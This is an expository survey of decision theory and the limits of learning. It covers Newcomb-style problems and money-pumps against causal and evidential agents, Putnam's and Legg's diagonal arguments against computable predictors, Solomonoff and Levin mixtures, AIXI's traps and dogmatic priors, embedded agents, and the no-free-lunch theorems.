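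Meacham's agents act as they would have bound themselves to act before they had any evidence, given their initial credences. But Greene notes that without evidence, an agent doesn't know whether the forecast has already been made. Against a nearly perfect predictor, binding herself to take one box costs her $1,000 either way, and gains her $1,000,000 if the forecast hasn't been made yet. She should therefore bind herself only if she thinks the chance that it hasn't been made is more than one in a thousand, and it's unclear what probability she would assign. Greene concludes that none of these theories is entirely satisfactory.

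Schwarz rejects the aim itself, because he thinks it is better to be irrational in some situations. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting reactions demands $1, just once, to keep a secret that would ruin you. Functional decision theory can tell you to refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left someone known to refuse alone. Schwarz finds this advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

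Much of the dispute about who does better depends on whom one counts. Among people who have received the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do better. If one also counts people whom the blackmailer left alone, refusers can do better on average. Among people who see a full box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000, but one-boxers see a full box far more often. Schwarz agrees that an engineer might care about such averages, and that selfish agents might do better over their lives with functional decision theory, but he denies that this makes the theory's advice rational.

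He also argues that an engineer could get many of the same benefits by changing what a causal agent wants. Suppose a prisoner and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish causal agent confesses. If she cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she tries to minimize their total, which is 2 years if both stay silent and 10 otherwise, so silence is never worse and sometimes better. Likewise, a causal agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer.

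If Newcomb's problem is unfair because it gives agents unequal opportunities, a better test would give them the same opportunities and still leave one of them poorer. The philosopher Ian Wells claims to have found such a case, in which followers of evidential theory end up poorer than followers of causal theory. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory, denies that the example shows this.

### Never losing money voluntarily

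Oesterheld and Conitzer think it unrealistic to ask that a theory always earn the most, since a problem can reward people for using another theory. They focus on a weaker standard, that an agent should never lose money when it could have walked away losing nothing. Other people also have a reason to set up problems in which an agent breaks this rule, since they can profit from them. Newcomb's problem doesn't lead a causal agent to break the rule, because a causal agent who expects the opaque box to be empty would never pay more than $1,000 to play.

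Skalse's method can't easily show that every theory fails this standard. Suppose a box costs $1 and contains $3 if XDT forbids buying it, and nothing if XDT permits it. If XDT forbids the purchase, its followers miss a $2 profit but lose nothing. A rule of never buying anything would also pass, so passing isn't enough to make a theory good.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that causal theory fails. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and the buyer cannot randomise in a way she can't foresee. Any box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average and he loses an average of $0.25. Evidential theory tells him to decline, which would lose him nothing.

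A causal buyer treats the contents as fixed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or neither, respectively. These add up to 1.

Chance that box 1 is full: p₀ + p₂

Chance that box 2 is full: p₀ + p₁

Sum of the two chances: 1 + p₀

Since the buyer's probabilities that each of the two boxes is full add up to at least 1, he must give at least one box a 50% or better chance of being full. That box seems to him worth at least $1.50, so he buys it, expecting a profit of at least $0.50. Once he has paid, he treats his choice as evidence about the prediction and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only $0.75. He can't blame his loss on a worse offer, as he could in Newcomb's problem, because he was as free as anyone to keep his money.

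The seller can even make the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He would have lost nothing by declining both offers.

Evidential theory has a similar weakness. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. She demands $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't, and her message explains this. An evidential agent that gets the message treats paying as proof that there is no scandal, so it pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million, even though paying has no effect on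 whether there is a scandal. An agent disposed to pay loses $100.2 million on average, including losses from scandals, while one disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million.

An agent who follows logical decision theory declines the seller's boxes and refuses the researcher. Whether such an agent always meets the standard depends on the point from which its outcomes are counted. In Schwarz's blackmail case, the victim follows the theory and accepts ruin rather than pay $1. This is a bad result counted from when the demand arrives, but people who would refuse seldom receive the demand, so following the theory can work out better when outcomes are counted from earlier.

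The seller in Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer can succeed with any prediction accuracy above 50% if she adjusts the prize. This matters because one causalist objection they consider is that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. At 51%, she could put in $2.02 instead of $3. The causal buyer would then value one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, but the box he bought would really be worth about $0.99. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

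The buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin, if the seller could not predict how it would land. He would then find $3 half the time and make $0.50 on average. But ordinary causal theory never requires him to toss the coin, and a seller who sees him toss it could empty the boxes.

A causalist might instead say that such a strange offer is irrelevant, much as a car's performance underwater is irrelevant to how good a car it is. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show causal theory at its best. A causalist could also defend Monday's payment by saying that people often have good reason to see a decision differently at different times. For example, an agent in Newcomb's problem can influence the prediction before it is made but not afterward. But the agent's influence doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday, because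 the seller has already made her prediction by Monday.

The remaining option is to change the theory. One change is to require a ratifiable choice, meaning one that still looks best to an agent who knows he will make it. This doesn't help. If the buyer knew he would buy box 1, he would prefer box 2, and if he knew he would buy box 2, he would prefer box 1. If he knew he would buy neither, he would expect both to be full and want one. Another change is to require him to follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. This prevents the $0.20 payment, but not the loss when he faces only Tuesday's offer.

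A more promising change is to let the buyer consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable one. He then buys neither box, because either might well be empty. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because this adds $1,000 whatever the probabilities are. But the change means giving up a principle that standard expected utility theory satisfies: if one of two bets pays exactly when the other doesn't, a rational agent should always accept at least one of them.

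## Why no computable learner succeeds in every environment

Some disputes about fairness disappear when an agent only has to predict. Suppose it guesses each bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it. Every agent sees the same sequence, no agent's guesses affect it, and a correct guess earns the same reward whichever agent makes it. Even so, for any computable predictor there is a sequence that it never learns to predict and that another computable predictor gets entirely right.

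### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof of this in 1963, while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to develop a formal logic for learning from experience. Putnam thought that a method of this kind should be computable and should eventually pick up any computable pattern. He showed that no method can meet both requirements. His proof was fairly involved, but Sterkenburg (2026) gives a much shorter one in *Solomonoff Induction*.

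Sterkenburg's predictors give a probability for each possible value of the next bit. An adversary can defeat a predictor by running it on the sequence so far and choosing as the next bit a value to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. Repeating this produces an endless sequence, which is computable because the predictor is. However much of the sequence the predictor sees, it never gives the correct next bit a probability above 50%.

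One simple predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. Before the first bit there is a tie, so it guesses 0, and the builder starts the sequence with 1. Now 1 is more common, so the predictor guesses 1, and the builder adds a 0, which restores the tie. Repeating these steps gives 101010..., and the predictor gets every bit wrong, even though the rule "start with 1, then alternate" would get them all right.

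Reversing the predictor doesn't solve the problem. A rule that guesses the rarer bit, and 1 in a tie, predicts 101010... perfectly. But it is wrong about every bit of 000000..., which the original predictor always gets right. Adding an exception for alternating bits doesn't help either, for the same reason that exceptions didn't protect XDT from Skalse's boxes.

### How simple the hard sequences are

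This would matter less if only very complicated sequences could defeat a good predictor. The complexity of a sequence is usually measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A sequence of a million 0s has very low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of tosses can produce it.

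The choice of programming language changes the measure by at most a constant. If a 10,000-bit program can translate from one language into another, switching to the second language adds at most 10,000 bits to the complexity of any sequence. The complexity of a predictor is likewise the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), proves that every computable predictor is wrong at every step of some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself. If K stands for complexity, p for the predictor and ω for the sequence:

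K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

The constant c is the same for every predictor. A program that produces ω needs only a copy of p and some fixed instructions to run p, output the opposite of the bit p predicts, and repeat. If p takes 5,000 bits and the instructions take 200, the complexity of ω is at most 5,200.

It follows that a predictor able to learn many sequences must itself be complex. Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes no more mistakes after some point. Suppose p learns every sequence with a complexity of n or less. It doesn't learn ω, so ω must have a complexity above n. But the complexity of ω is at most K(p) + c, so:

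K(p) > n − c

This limit is close to the best possible, because a predictor with a complexity of about n + 2 log₂ n is enough. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,020 bits plus a constant. The predictor stores the number of programs of n bits or fewer that produce output forever. In each round it runs all programs of n bits or fewer in parallel until that many have produced enough bits, then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Eventually only the programs that never stop producing output produce enough bits, and the predictor settles on one that is right. No program can compute the stored number for every n, since the predictor could then be much shorter than Legg's limit allows.

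The limit applies to learning every sequence up to a given complexity. A very simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million coin tosses followed by endless 0s, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every term after the tosses.

The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. This includes any sequence anyone could generate in practice. But the predictor is too slow to use. To guess the bit after the hundredth, it runs about 2¹⁰¹ programs for up to 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all.

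Predictors that people can run in practice are much easier to defeat. Reversing a predicted bit takes almost no time, so a program can generate the sequence that defeats a fast predictor almost as quickly as the predictor runs. Legg's results therefore also hold for complexity measures that account for computing time.

Mathematical proof isn't a reliable way to identify powerful predictors either. For any consistent system of axioms rich enough to state the question, there is some n beyond which the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity n. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The program would need only a description of n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so the predictor would be far simpler than any predictor that learns all those sequences can be. Legg estimates that the limit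 is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

### Why randomising does not help

A predictor that tosses a coin for each guess is right about half the time on any sequence. It does better than a predictor that is always wrong, but much worse than a rule that predicts the sequence perfectly.

If a predictor guesses at random with varying probabilities, the builder can estimate those probabilities by simulating it, then add whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor's chance of being right is then never much above 50%. Unlike the host in the ten-box problem, the builder doesn't need the exact probabilities. If the builder mistakes a 51% chance for a 49% chance, the predictor still has only a 51% chance of guessing that bit correctly.

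### Solomonoff's mixture

A predictor that doesn't have to be computable can learn every computable pattern. One such predictor, from a paper Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, considers every computable hypothesis about where a sequence comes from. A hypothesis can be definite, such as "the bits alternate", or give only probabilities, such as "each bit is 1 with probability 70%".

Each hypothesis μ gives a probability μ(x) to any string of bits x. The predictor starts with a prior that gives each hypothesis a positive weight w(μ), and the weights add up to at most 1. The probability it gives to x is the weighted sum:

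ξ(x) = Σ w(μ) × μ(x)

The predictor calculates the probability of the next bit by dividing the probability of the string with that bit added by the probability of the string so far. This gives more influence to the hypotheses that have predicted well.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. One is that the sequence is 101010..., with a weight of ¼, and the other is that each bit is a fair coin toss, with a weight of ¾. The mixture of the two gives the first bit a 62.5% chance of being 1. After 1010101010, a string with a probability of only 1 in 1,024 under the coin hypothesis, the mixture gives the next bit a 99.85% chance of being 1.

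A common way to score such predictions is log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that actually occurred. A bit costs nothing if the predictor was certain of it, 1 if the predictor gave it 50%, and 3 if the predictor gave it 12.5%. The total loss on a string x is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the whole string. Since ξ(x) includes the term w(μ) × μ(x), it can't be smaller than that term. The mixture's regret, which is how much more it loses than someone who used μ from the start, therefore has a fixed limit:

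Regret ≤ −log₂ w(μ)

In the example, the mixture loses at most 2 more than the alternating rule on every sequence, however long. Methods for combining rival forecasters have similar guarantees. If each hypothesis has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity, the mixture's loss exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the hypothesis's complexity, so it loses at most 100 more than a 100-bit hypothesis. If the bits come from a computable process, even a random one, the mixture's probabilities almost certainly converge to the true ones.

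This is consistent with Putnam's argument because the mixture over all computable hypotheses isn't computable, as Solomonoff noted. To calculate it, a program would need a list of every hypothesis whose probabilities some program can always work out. It could list all programs, but it has no general way to leave out the ones that never finish. If it could produce the right list, the mixture would be computable, which Putnam's argument rules out.

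A mixture over fewer hypotheses can be computable, but a builder can then find a sequence that it fails to learn. With the two hypotheses above, the builder starts with 0, which rules out the alternating sequence. From then on, the mixture gives 0 and 1 a 50% chance each, even if the builder continues with nothing but 0s.

Even the full mixture learns only computable patterns. If someone could work out its predictions and always choose the less likely next bit, the resulting sequence would defeat the mixture as surely as 101010... defeats the simple predictor. This sequence isn't computable, so it doesn't violate the mixture's guarantee. But Sterkenburg points out that it is hard to know whether nature produces only computable sequences. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that, as far as he knew, nature didn't share statisticians' computability restrictions.

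### Levin's version

Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, got around the listing problem by including programs that may get stuck. These can produce a few bits and then stop, so the probabilities of continuing with 0 and with 1 may add up to less than the probability of the string so far. But a program can list the full set, since it no longer has to identify which ones finish.

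Levin's hypotheses assign semi-computable probabilities to strings, which means that a program can produce estimates that never fall and that get arbitrarily close to the true value, although it may be impossible to tell how close they are at any given time. The mixture of all these hypotheses is also semi-computable, so it is one of them. This avoids the original difficulty, which was that the mixture of all computable hypotheses isn't computable.

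Counting semi-computable predictors as usable methods may not make Putnam's two conditions compatible, because a prediction is the ratio of two probabilities, and the ratio of two rising estimates can fall. Suppose a program estimates the probability of a string at 0.20 and of the same string followed by 1 at 0.10. It therefore puts the chance that the next bit is 1 at 50%. If the estimates later rise to 0.30 and 0.12, this chance falls to 40%.

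A second diagonal argument shows that the predictions can't be semi-computable. If they were, a builder could add 1s to a sequence until the estimated chance of another 1 rose above 50%. This would happen eventually, because the mixture learns every computable sequence, including one that ends in endless 1s. Since the estimates never fall, the true chance would also be above 50%. The builder would then add a 0 and start again. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the mixture would keep giving a 1 more than a 50% chance just before a 0, which contradicts the fact that it learns every computable sequence.

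This shows that the predictions of Levin's mixture fall outside the class of methods that was supposed to include them. It doesn't give a computable sequence that the mixture fails to learn. The predictions are only limit-computable, meaning a program's estimates eventually settle on the right value but may first move away from it. Counting all limit-computable predictors as usable doesn't help, because Putnam's original argument then shows that none of them can learn every limit-computable sequence. Each further widening of this kind leads to the same problem.

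Sterkenburg, who draws on his 2018 dissertation, concludes that there is no universal method of prediction. Anyone who used Levin's mixture would have to decide when to stop improving an estimate and make a prediction. If a program made this decision, the whole method would be computable, so it would fail on some computable sequence. If no program could make the decision, it is hard to see how a person could follow the method.

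Defenders often treat the mixture as an ideal to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable predictor counts as an approximation given a suitable programming language, and that no approximation can learn all computable patterns. He also doubts that the mixture justifies preferring simple hypotheses. Its weights usually favour short programs, but the proof that it learns requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight.

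He may be a little too dismissive of approximations. A computable mixture still has bounded regret relative to each hypothesis it includes, which is a useful guarantee. But someone has to choose the hypotheses and their weights, and this choice is an inductive bias that makes the method succeed on some sequences and fail on others.

### Agents that act

A predictor sees the correct bit whatever it guesses, so it learns as much from a wrong guess as from a right one. An agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, some of which may be permanent.

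Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to such agents in 2000 by defining one called AIXI. It considers all environments that programs can describe, in Levin's broad sense, and gives more weight to simpler ones. It then follows a policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

Here w(ν) is the weight of environment ν, and V(π, ν) is π's expected total reward in ν. Each round's reward is between 0 and 1, later rewards count for less, and the total is also scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As AIXI sees more, it updates the weights by the usual rules of probability. The same sum is essentially the score that Legg and Hutter proposed for ranking agents by intelligence.

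Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a room where the agent receives a reward of ½ and then returns to the hallway for the next round. The right door locks behind the agent and leads either to a trap, where the reward is 0 in every round from then on, or to a treasure room, where it is always 1. The agent can't tell which without going in.

| | Right door leads to a trap | Right door leads to treasure |
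|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | ½ per round | ½ per round |
| Eventually goes right | 0 per round from then on | 1 per round from then on |

An agent that is certain to try everything eventually will end up in the trap if there is one, while an agent that never goes right will miss the treasure if there is one. Randomising can't avoid both losses. If an agent has probability q of ever going right, its long-run average is q/2 below the best possible with the trap and (1 − q)/2 below it with the treasure. These shortfalls add up to ½ for every q, so they can't both be zero.

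If AIXI has narrowed the possibilities to treasure or a trap, it goes right when it thinks treasure is more likely. Nothing it observes before opening the door can show whether this is correct. It learns the truth as soon as it enters, but by then it can't change the outcome.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, defeat AIXI with a starker example. The action AIXI takes first leads to "hell", where every reward is 0, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1. The environment only has to encode AIXI's first action, so it can be a very short program even though AIXI isn't computable. Giving up computability lets Solomonoff's mixture learn every computable sequence, but it doesn't let an agent that acts avoid such traps.

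### Doing best in the long run

Since no agent can avoid every trap, it may be fairer to judge an agent by how well it does from wherever it ends up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two such standards. Both use the agent's shortfall at each moment, which is the difference between the future reward it will get and the most that any policy could get from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, this shortfall shrinks to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of its shortfalls so far shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

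An agent can enter a trap and still meet both standards. For example, an agent locked in a room with no rewards is doing as well as any agent could in its position, so its shortfall is zero. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as an unfortunate but apparently unavoidable feature of learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

Even so, they prove that no agent is strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment, provided that its discounting of later rewards is computable. Suppose an agent values each round's reward 1% less than the previous round's. In one environment, pressing "up" gives a reward of ½ and pressing "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pressing "down", because each press forfeits ½. A second environment is identical until after the agent's last press of "down". From then on, pressing "down" 29 times in a row raises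 the reward to 1 per round for as long as the agent keeps pressing it. The agent never discovers this, so it continues to receive ½, while the better plan is worth about 0.75 even after counting the 29 rounds without reward.

A weakly optimal agent avoids this problem by exploring forever. But no deterministic computable agent can be weakly optimal either. For any such agent, there is an environment that runs the agent's program in each round to predict its action, then gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. The agent always gets 0, although a different action would have earned 1 in every round. This environment has no traps, since the reward is available in each round whatever the agent did before.

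Lattimore and Hutter found an agent that is almost certain to be weakly optimal if rewards lose a fixed percentage of their value each round. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and usually acts as if it were in the first one that fits what it has seen. In round k, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and these bursts get longer over time. The agent isn't computable, because no program can always find the first environment that fits.

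How far ahead an agent looks also matters. Suppose an agent gives round k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). In round 1,000, half the weight of the future lies beyond round 2,000, and the agent looks further ahead as the rounds go on. To find out what long plans can achieve, it would have to keep exploring for periods about as long as it has already run. This takes up too much of its time, so no agent with this weighting is weakly optimal, whether computable or not.

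Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a computable agent with a source of truly random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they think it unlikely. Legg's argument about random predictors is one reason for doubt. An environment could estimate the agent's probabilities and reward only the action it is less likely to take, so the agent would receive only about half of the available reward.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI isn't weakly optimal, because in some environments it stops exploring. It tries something new only if it expects to gain more than it loses, and at some point it may no longer expect this. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent that explores more and is weakly optimal whatever its prior, but it must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be disastrous. In the hallway, it could meet the standard by walking into the trap.

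These results may not matter much in practice. Lattimore and Hutter note that the environment that defeats a given computable agent is about as complex as the agent, and that the world doesn't usually seem designed to defeat anyone. They add that this could change if the environment contained other learning agents, since each might have to become more complex to keep up with the others.

### Priors that prevent learning

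The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference to a predictor, because a longer program for the true hypothesis adds a fixed amount to the regret. But Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of language, and therefore of prior, can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well.

For any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives a high weight to one extra environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever deviates, it receives no reward from then on. If AIXI starts out about 99% sure that it is in this environment and 1% sure that the usual mixture of environments is correct, deviating can be worth at most about 0.01, where 1 is the maximum. AIXI will therefore follow the policy if it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

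As long as AIXI obeys, the threatening environment and the usual mixture make exactly the same predictions, so no observation can lower the probability it assigns to the threat, however long it runs. In a prediction game that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, a prior that includes such a threat can make AIXI follow a policy that is right only a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time. The threat has no effect on a version of AIXI that maximizes only the next reward, and that version does succeed at prediction.

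AIXI is still coherent when it fails this way, because its probabilities obey all the usual rules and it chooses the best action according to them. Its prior may seem unreasonable, and Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind it are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural programming language. Requiring that ordinary programs be easy to translate into the language wouldn't rule out this prior, because with the numbers above, the translation adds only about seven bits.

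The choice of prior also affects any intelligence score that averages over environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test weights environments by AIXI's own prior, but it can score close to the lowest possible under a different one. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the highest possible under some prior.

Pareto optimality is a standard that needs no weights. An agent meets it if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which once seemed a point in its favour, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too. Suppose a rival does better than some agent in one environment. The two must at some point respond differently to the same history. Another environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's choice is made and 0 forever otherwise. The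 agent does better than the rival there, however badly it acts elsewhere. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't show which agents are rational, and neither, by itself, does the fact that every computable agent fails in some environment.

### Environments that contain the agent

AIXI also has trouble with environments that contain agents like itself. No program can reproduce AIXI's choices, even as the limit of a series of estimates. An environment that includes a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and the first AIXI gives that environment zero probability whatever the evidence. In such an environment, AIXI's predictions about its own future are no longer guaranteed to become accurate.

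Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't work. Suppose Ann and Beth are playing a repeated game, and Ann adds Beth's exact policy to her list of possibilities. This can change Ann's own policy, so Beth has to add Ann's new policy to her list. That may change Beth's policy, which would make Ann's list out of date again. They need a set of hypotheses that already includes the best policies for agents who use that set.

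Earlier researchers showed that agents can include one another among their hypotheses if they use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Such a program can ask whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 50%, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes at random half the time, the chance is exactly 50%, and in that case the oracle may give either answer. Agents that use such an oracle aren't computable.

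These agents still treat themselves as separate from the environment. A real agent is part of the world, and others in it may be trying to predict what the agent will do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose a framework in which an agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions and observations, and it can treat each action as evidence about everything else.

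This matters most when an agent meets others like it. If two agents each need a 1,000-bit program, describing two unrelated ones takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. A prior that favours simple universes therefore favours those in which agents resemble one another. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, an agent with this prior takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues deliberately have their agents rate actions using evidential decision theory, so the agents presumably share that theory's weaknesses.

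Meulemans and colleagues let the agents predict one another by using a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that mixes over programs able to consult the predictor itself. They prove that such a predictor exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, it gives no weight to output from programs that get stuck. The tradeoff is that all agents using it must share the same prior and can consult it only a limited number of times before each action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. A version of the framework based on reflective oracles allows different priors and unlimited planning.

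Both versions contain parts that no program can compute, so any computable approximation will fail on some sequences. An agent that predicts itself correctly also may not know what would happen if it acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any set of deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs under which each agent thinks its policy is best and never sees evidence against this. For example, each agent might believe that any change would be catastrophic. They also show that, with an unlucky choice of programming language, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to settle on the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even in a computable environment.

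## Average performance over all possible problems

The "no-free-lunch" theorems, which the physicist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s, show that for a large family of learning problems, no agent can do better on average than its rivals if every possible problem counts equally.

### Three bits

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with someone who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. With 1 for tasty and 0 for not, three days have eight possible sequences. A deterministic predictor needs a guess for each of seven possible histories: one for the first day, two for the second and four for the third. So there are 2⁷ = 128 such predictors. The table gives the number of correct guesses for three of them.

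| Sequence | Always guess 0 | Guess 0, then copy the last bit | Guess 0, then reverse the last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each of the 128 predictors gets three bits right on one sequence, two on three sequences, one on three sequences and none on one. To see why, suppose a predictor's results are "right, wrong, right". Its first guess is fixed and right, so the first bit is the same as that guess. The first bit determines the second guess, which is wrong, so the second bit is the opposite of that guess. The first two bits determine the third guess, which is right, so the third bit is the same as that guess. The same reasoning works for any predictor and any pattern of results, so for each predictor, each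 of the eight patterns matches exactly one of the eight sequences.

Two predictors can perform equally well on average even if one beats the other more often. Always guessing 0 beats copying on three sequences, by one bit each. Copying wins on only two, 011 and 111, but by three bits in total.

### The general theorems

Wolpert's first theorems concern learning from labelled examples. Suppose bowls of oatmeal differ in temperature, colour and smell, with two possibilities for each, so there are eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two tastes good or bad. There are four possible combinations, all consistent with what the learner knows. Whatever it guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one.

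Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, states the general result. Let d be the training data, and measure a learner's error only on inputs that don't appear in d, since it could get the others right by memory. If every possible rule linking inputs to labels is equally likely, then for any two learners A and B:

E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B)

With two possible labels, both sides equal 50%.

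The No Free Lunch theorems apply even to procedures that scientists take for granted, such as cross-validation. In cross-validation, a scientist holds back part of the data, trains several learning methods on the rest, and chooses the one that does best on the part held back. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that a scientist who chose the worst method instead would do just as well on average over all possible rules. He doubts that any scientist would prefer to do that. In his view, the preference for cross-validation must rest on some assumption about which problems are likely, but nobody has managed to state it formally.

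The theorems also depend on how one scores predictions. Suppose a predictor can name any number from 0 to 1 and loses the square of its distance from the true bit. Always naming ½ loses 0.25 a round. A predictor that names only 0 or 1 loses 0.5 a round on average over all sequences, so always naming ½ does better even if every sequence counts equally.

The version of the no-free-lunch theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's standard textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), doesn't assume that all problems are equally likely. A learner receives m examples, drawn at random from a domain of more than 2m possible inputs. For every learner, there is a probability distribution over labelled examples for which some rule makes no errors, but the learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of choosing a rule with an error rate above 1/8. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025)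 gives a formal version of the theorem that a computer can check.

The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs and considers every way of labelling them. The examples cover at most half of these inputs. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong on half of the rest, so its average error is at least ½ × ½ = ¼. At least one labelling therefore gives an expected error of ¼ or more. If the learner's error on that labelling exceeded 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, its expected error would be less than 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8 = ¼, which is a contradiction.

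Here the equal weighting is only a step in the proof. The conclusion is that every learner fails on some problem that another learner could solve. Putnam's and Legg's arguments establish the same for computable predictors. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls such results "absolute" because they don't depend on how the problems are weighted.

Belot, like Legg, counts a sequence as learned as long as the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. Reversing a predictor's guesses then gives an "evil twin" that learns none of the sequences the original learns. But some predictors are better than others. Every computable predictor p fails to learn some computable sequence ω. A new predictor could guess the bits of ω for as long as the data match ω, then follow p if they stop matching. It would learn everything p learns, and ω as well. The same step can improve the new predictor,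 so no computable predictor is best.

### Giving every problem the same weight

If all sequences of a given length are equally likely, each bit is effectively a fair coin toss. After 99 ones in a row, the next bit is still as likely to be 0 as 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore see the equal weighting as an assumption that learning is impossible, which makes it unsurprising that no learner does better than another.

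Different weights give different results. Suppose that 0, 1, 2 and 3 tasty breakfasts are equally likely, and that sequences with the same number of tasty breakfasts are equally likely as well. Then 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six sequences each have a probability of 1/12. Copying the last bit now averages 1.83 correct guesses, and reversing it averages 1.17. If 010 and 101 were the most likely sequences instead, reversing would do better.

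Wolpert denies assuming that the world is like a series of coin tosses. He uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, and he thinks people who reject it must say which other weighting is correct. He also argues that his conclusion holds without it, because there are "as many priors" over the possible rules that favor A as favor B. To prove this, he averages over all priors, giving each the same weight. By symmetry, every rule ends up with the same average probability, so A and B do equally well on average. If A is better across some set of priors, B must be correspondingly better across the rest.

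In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz objects that giving every prior equal weight only moves the uniform assumption up a level. It amounts to a uniform prior over priors, which leads to the same predictions as a uniform prior over sequences. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar objection.

The objection seems right, and the result also depends on which priors one counts. Suppose breakfast has the same unknown chance of being tasty each day. Giving equal weight to every such chance from 0 to 1 also averages equally over priors, though over a much narrower set. But it gives exactly the weights of ¼ and 1/12 above, with which copying beats reversing.

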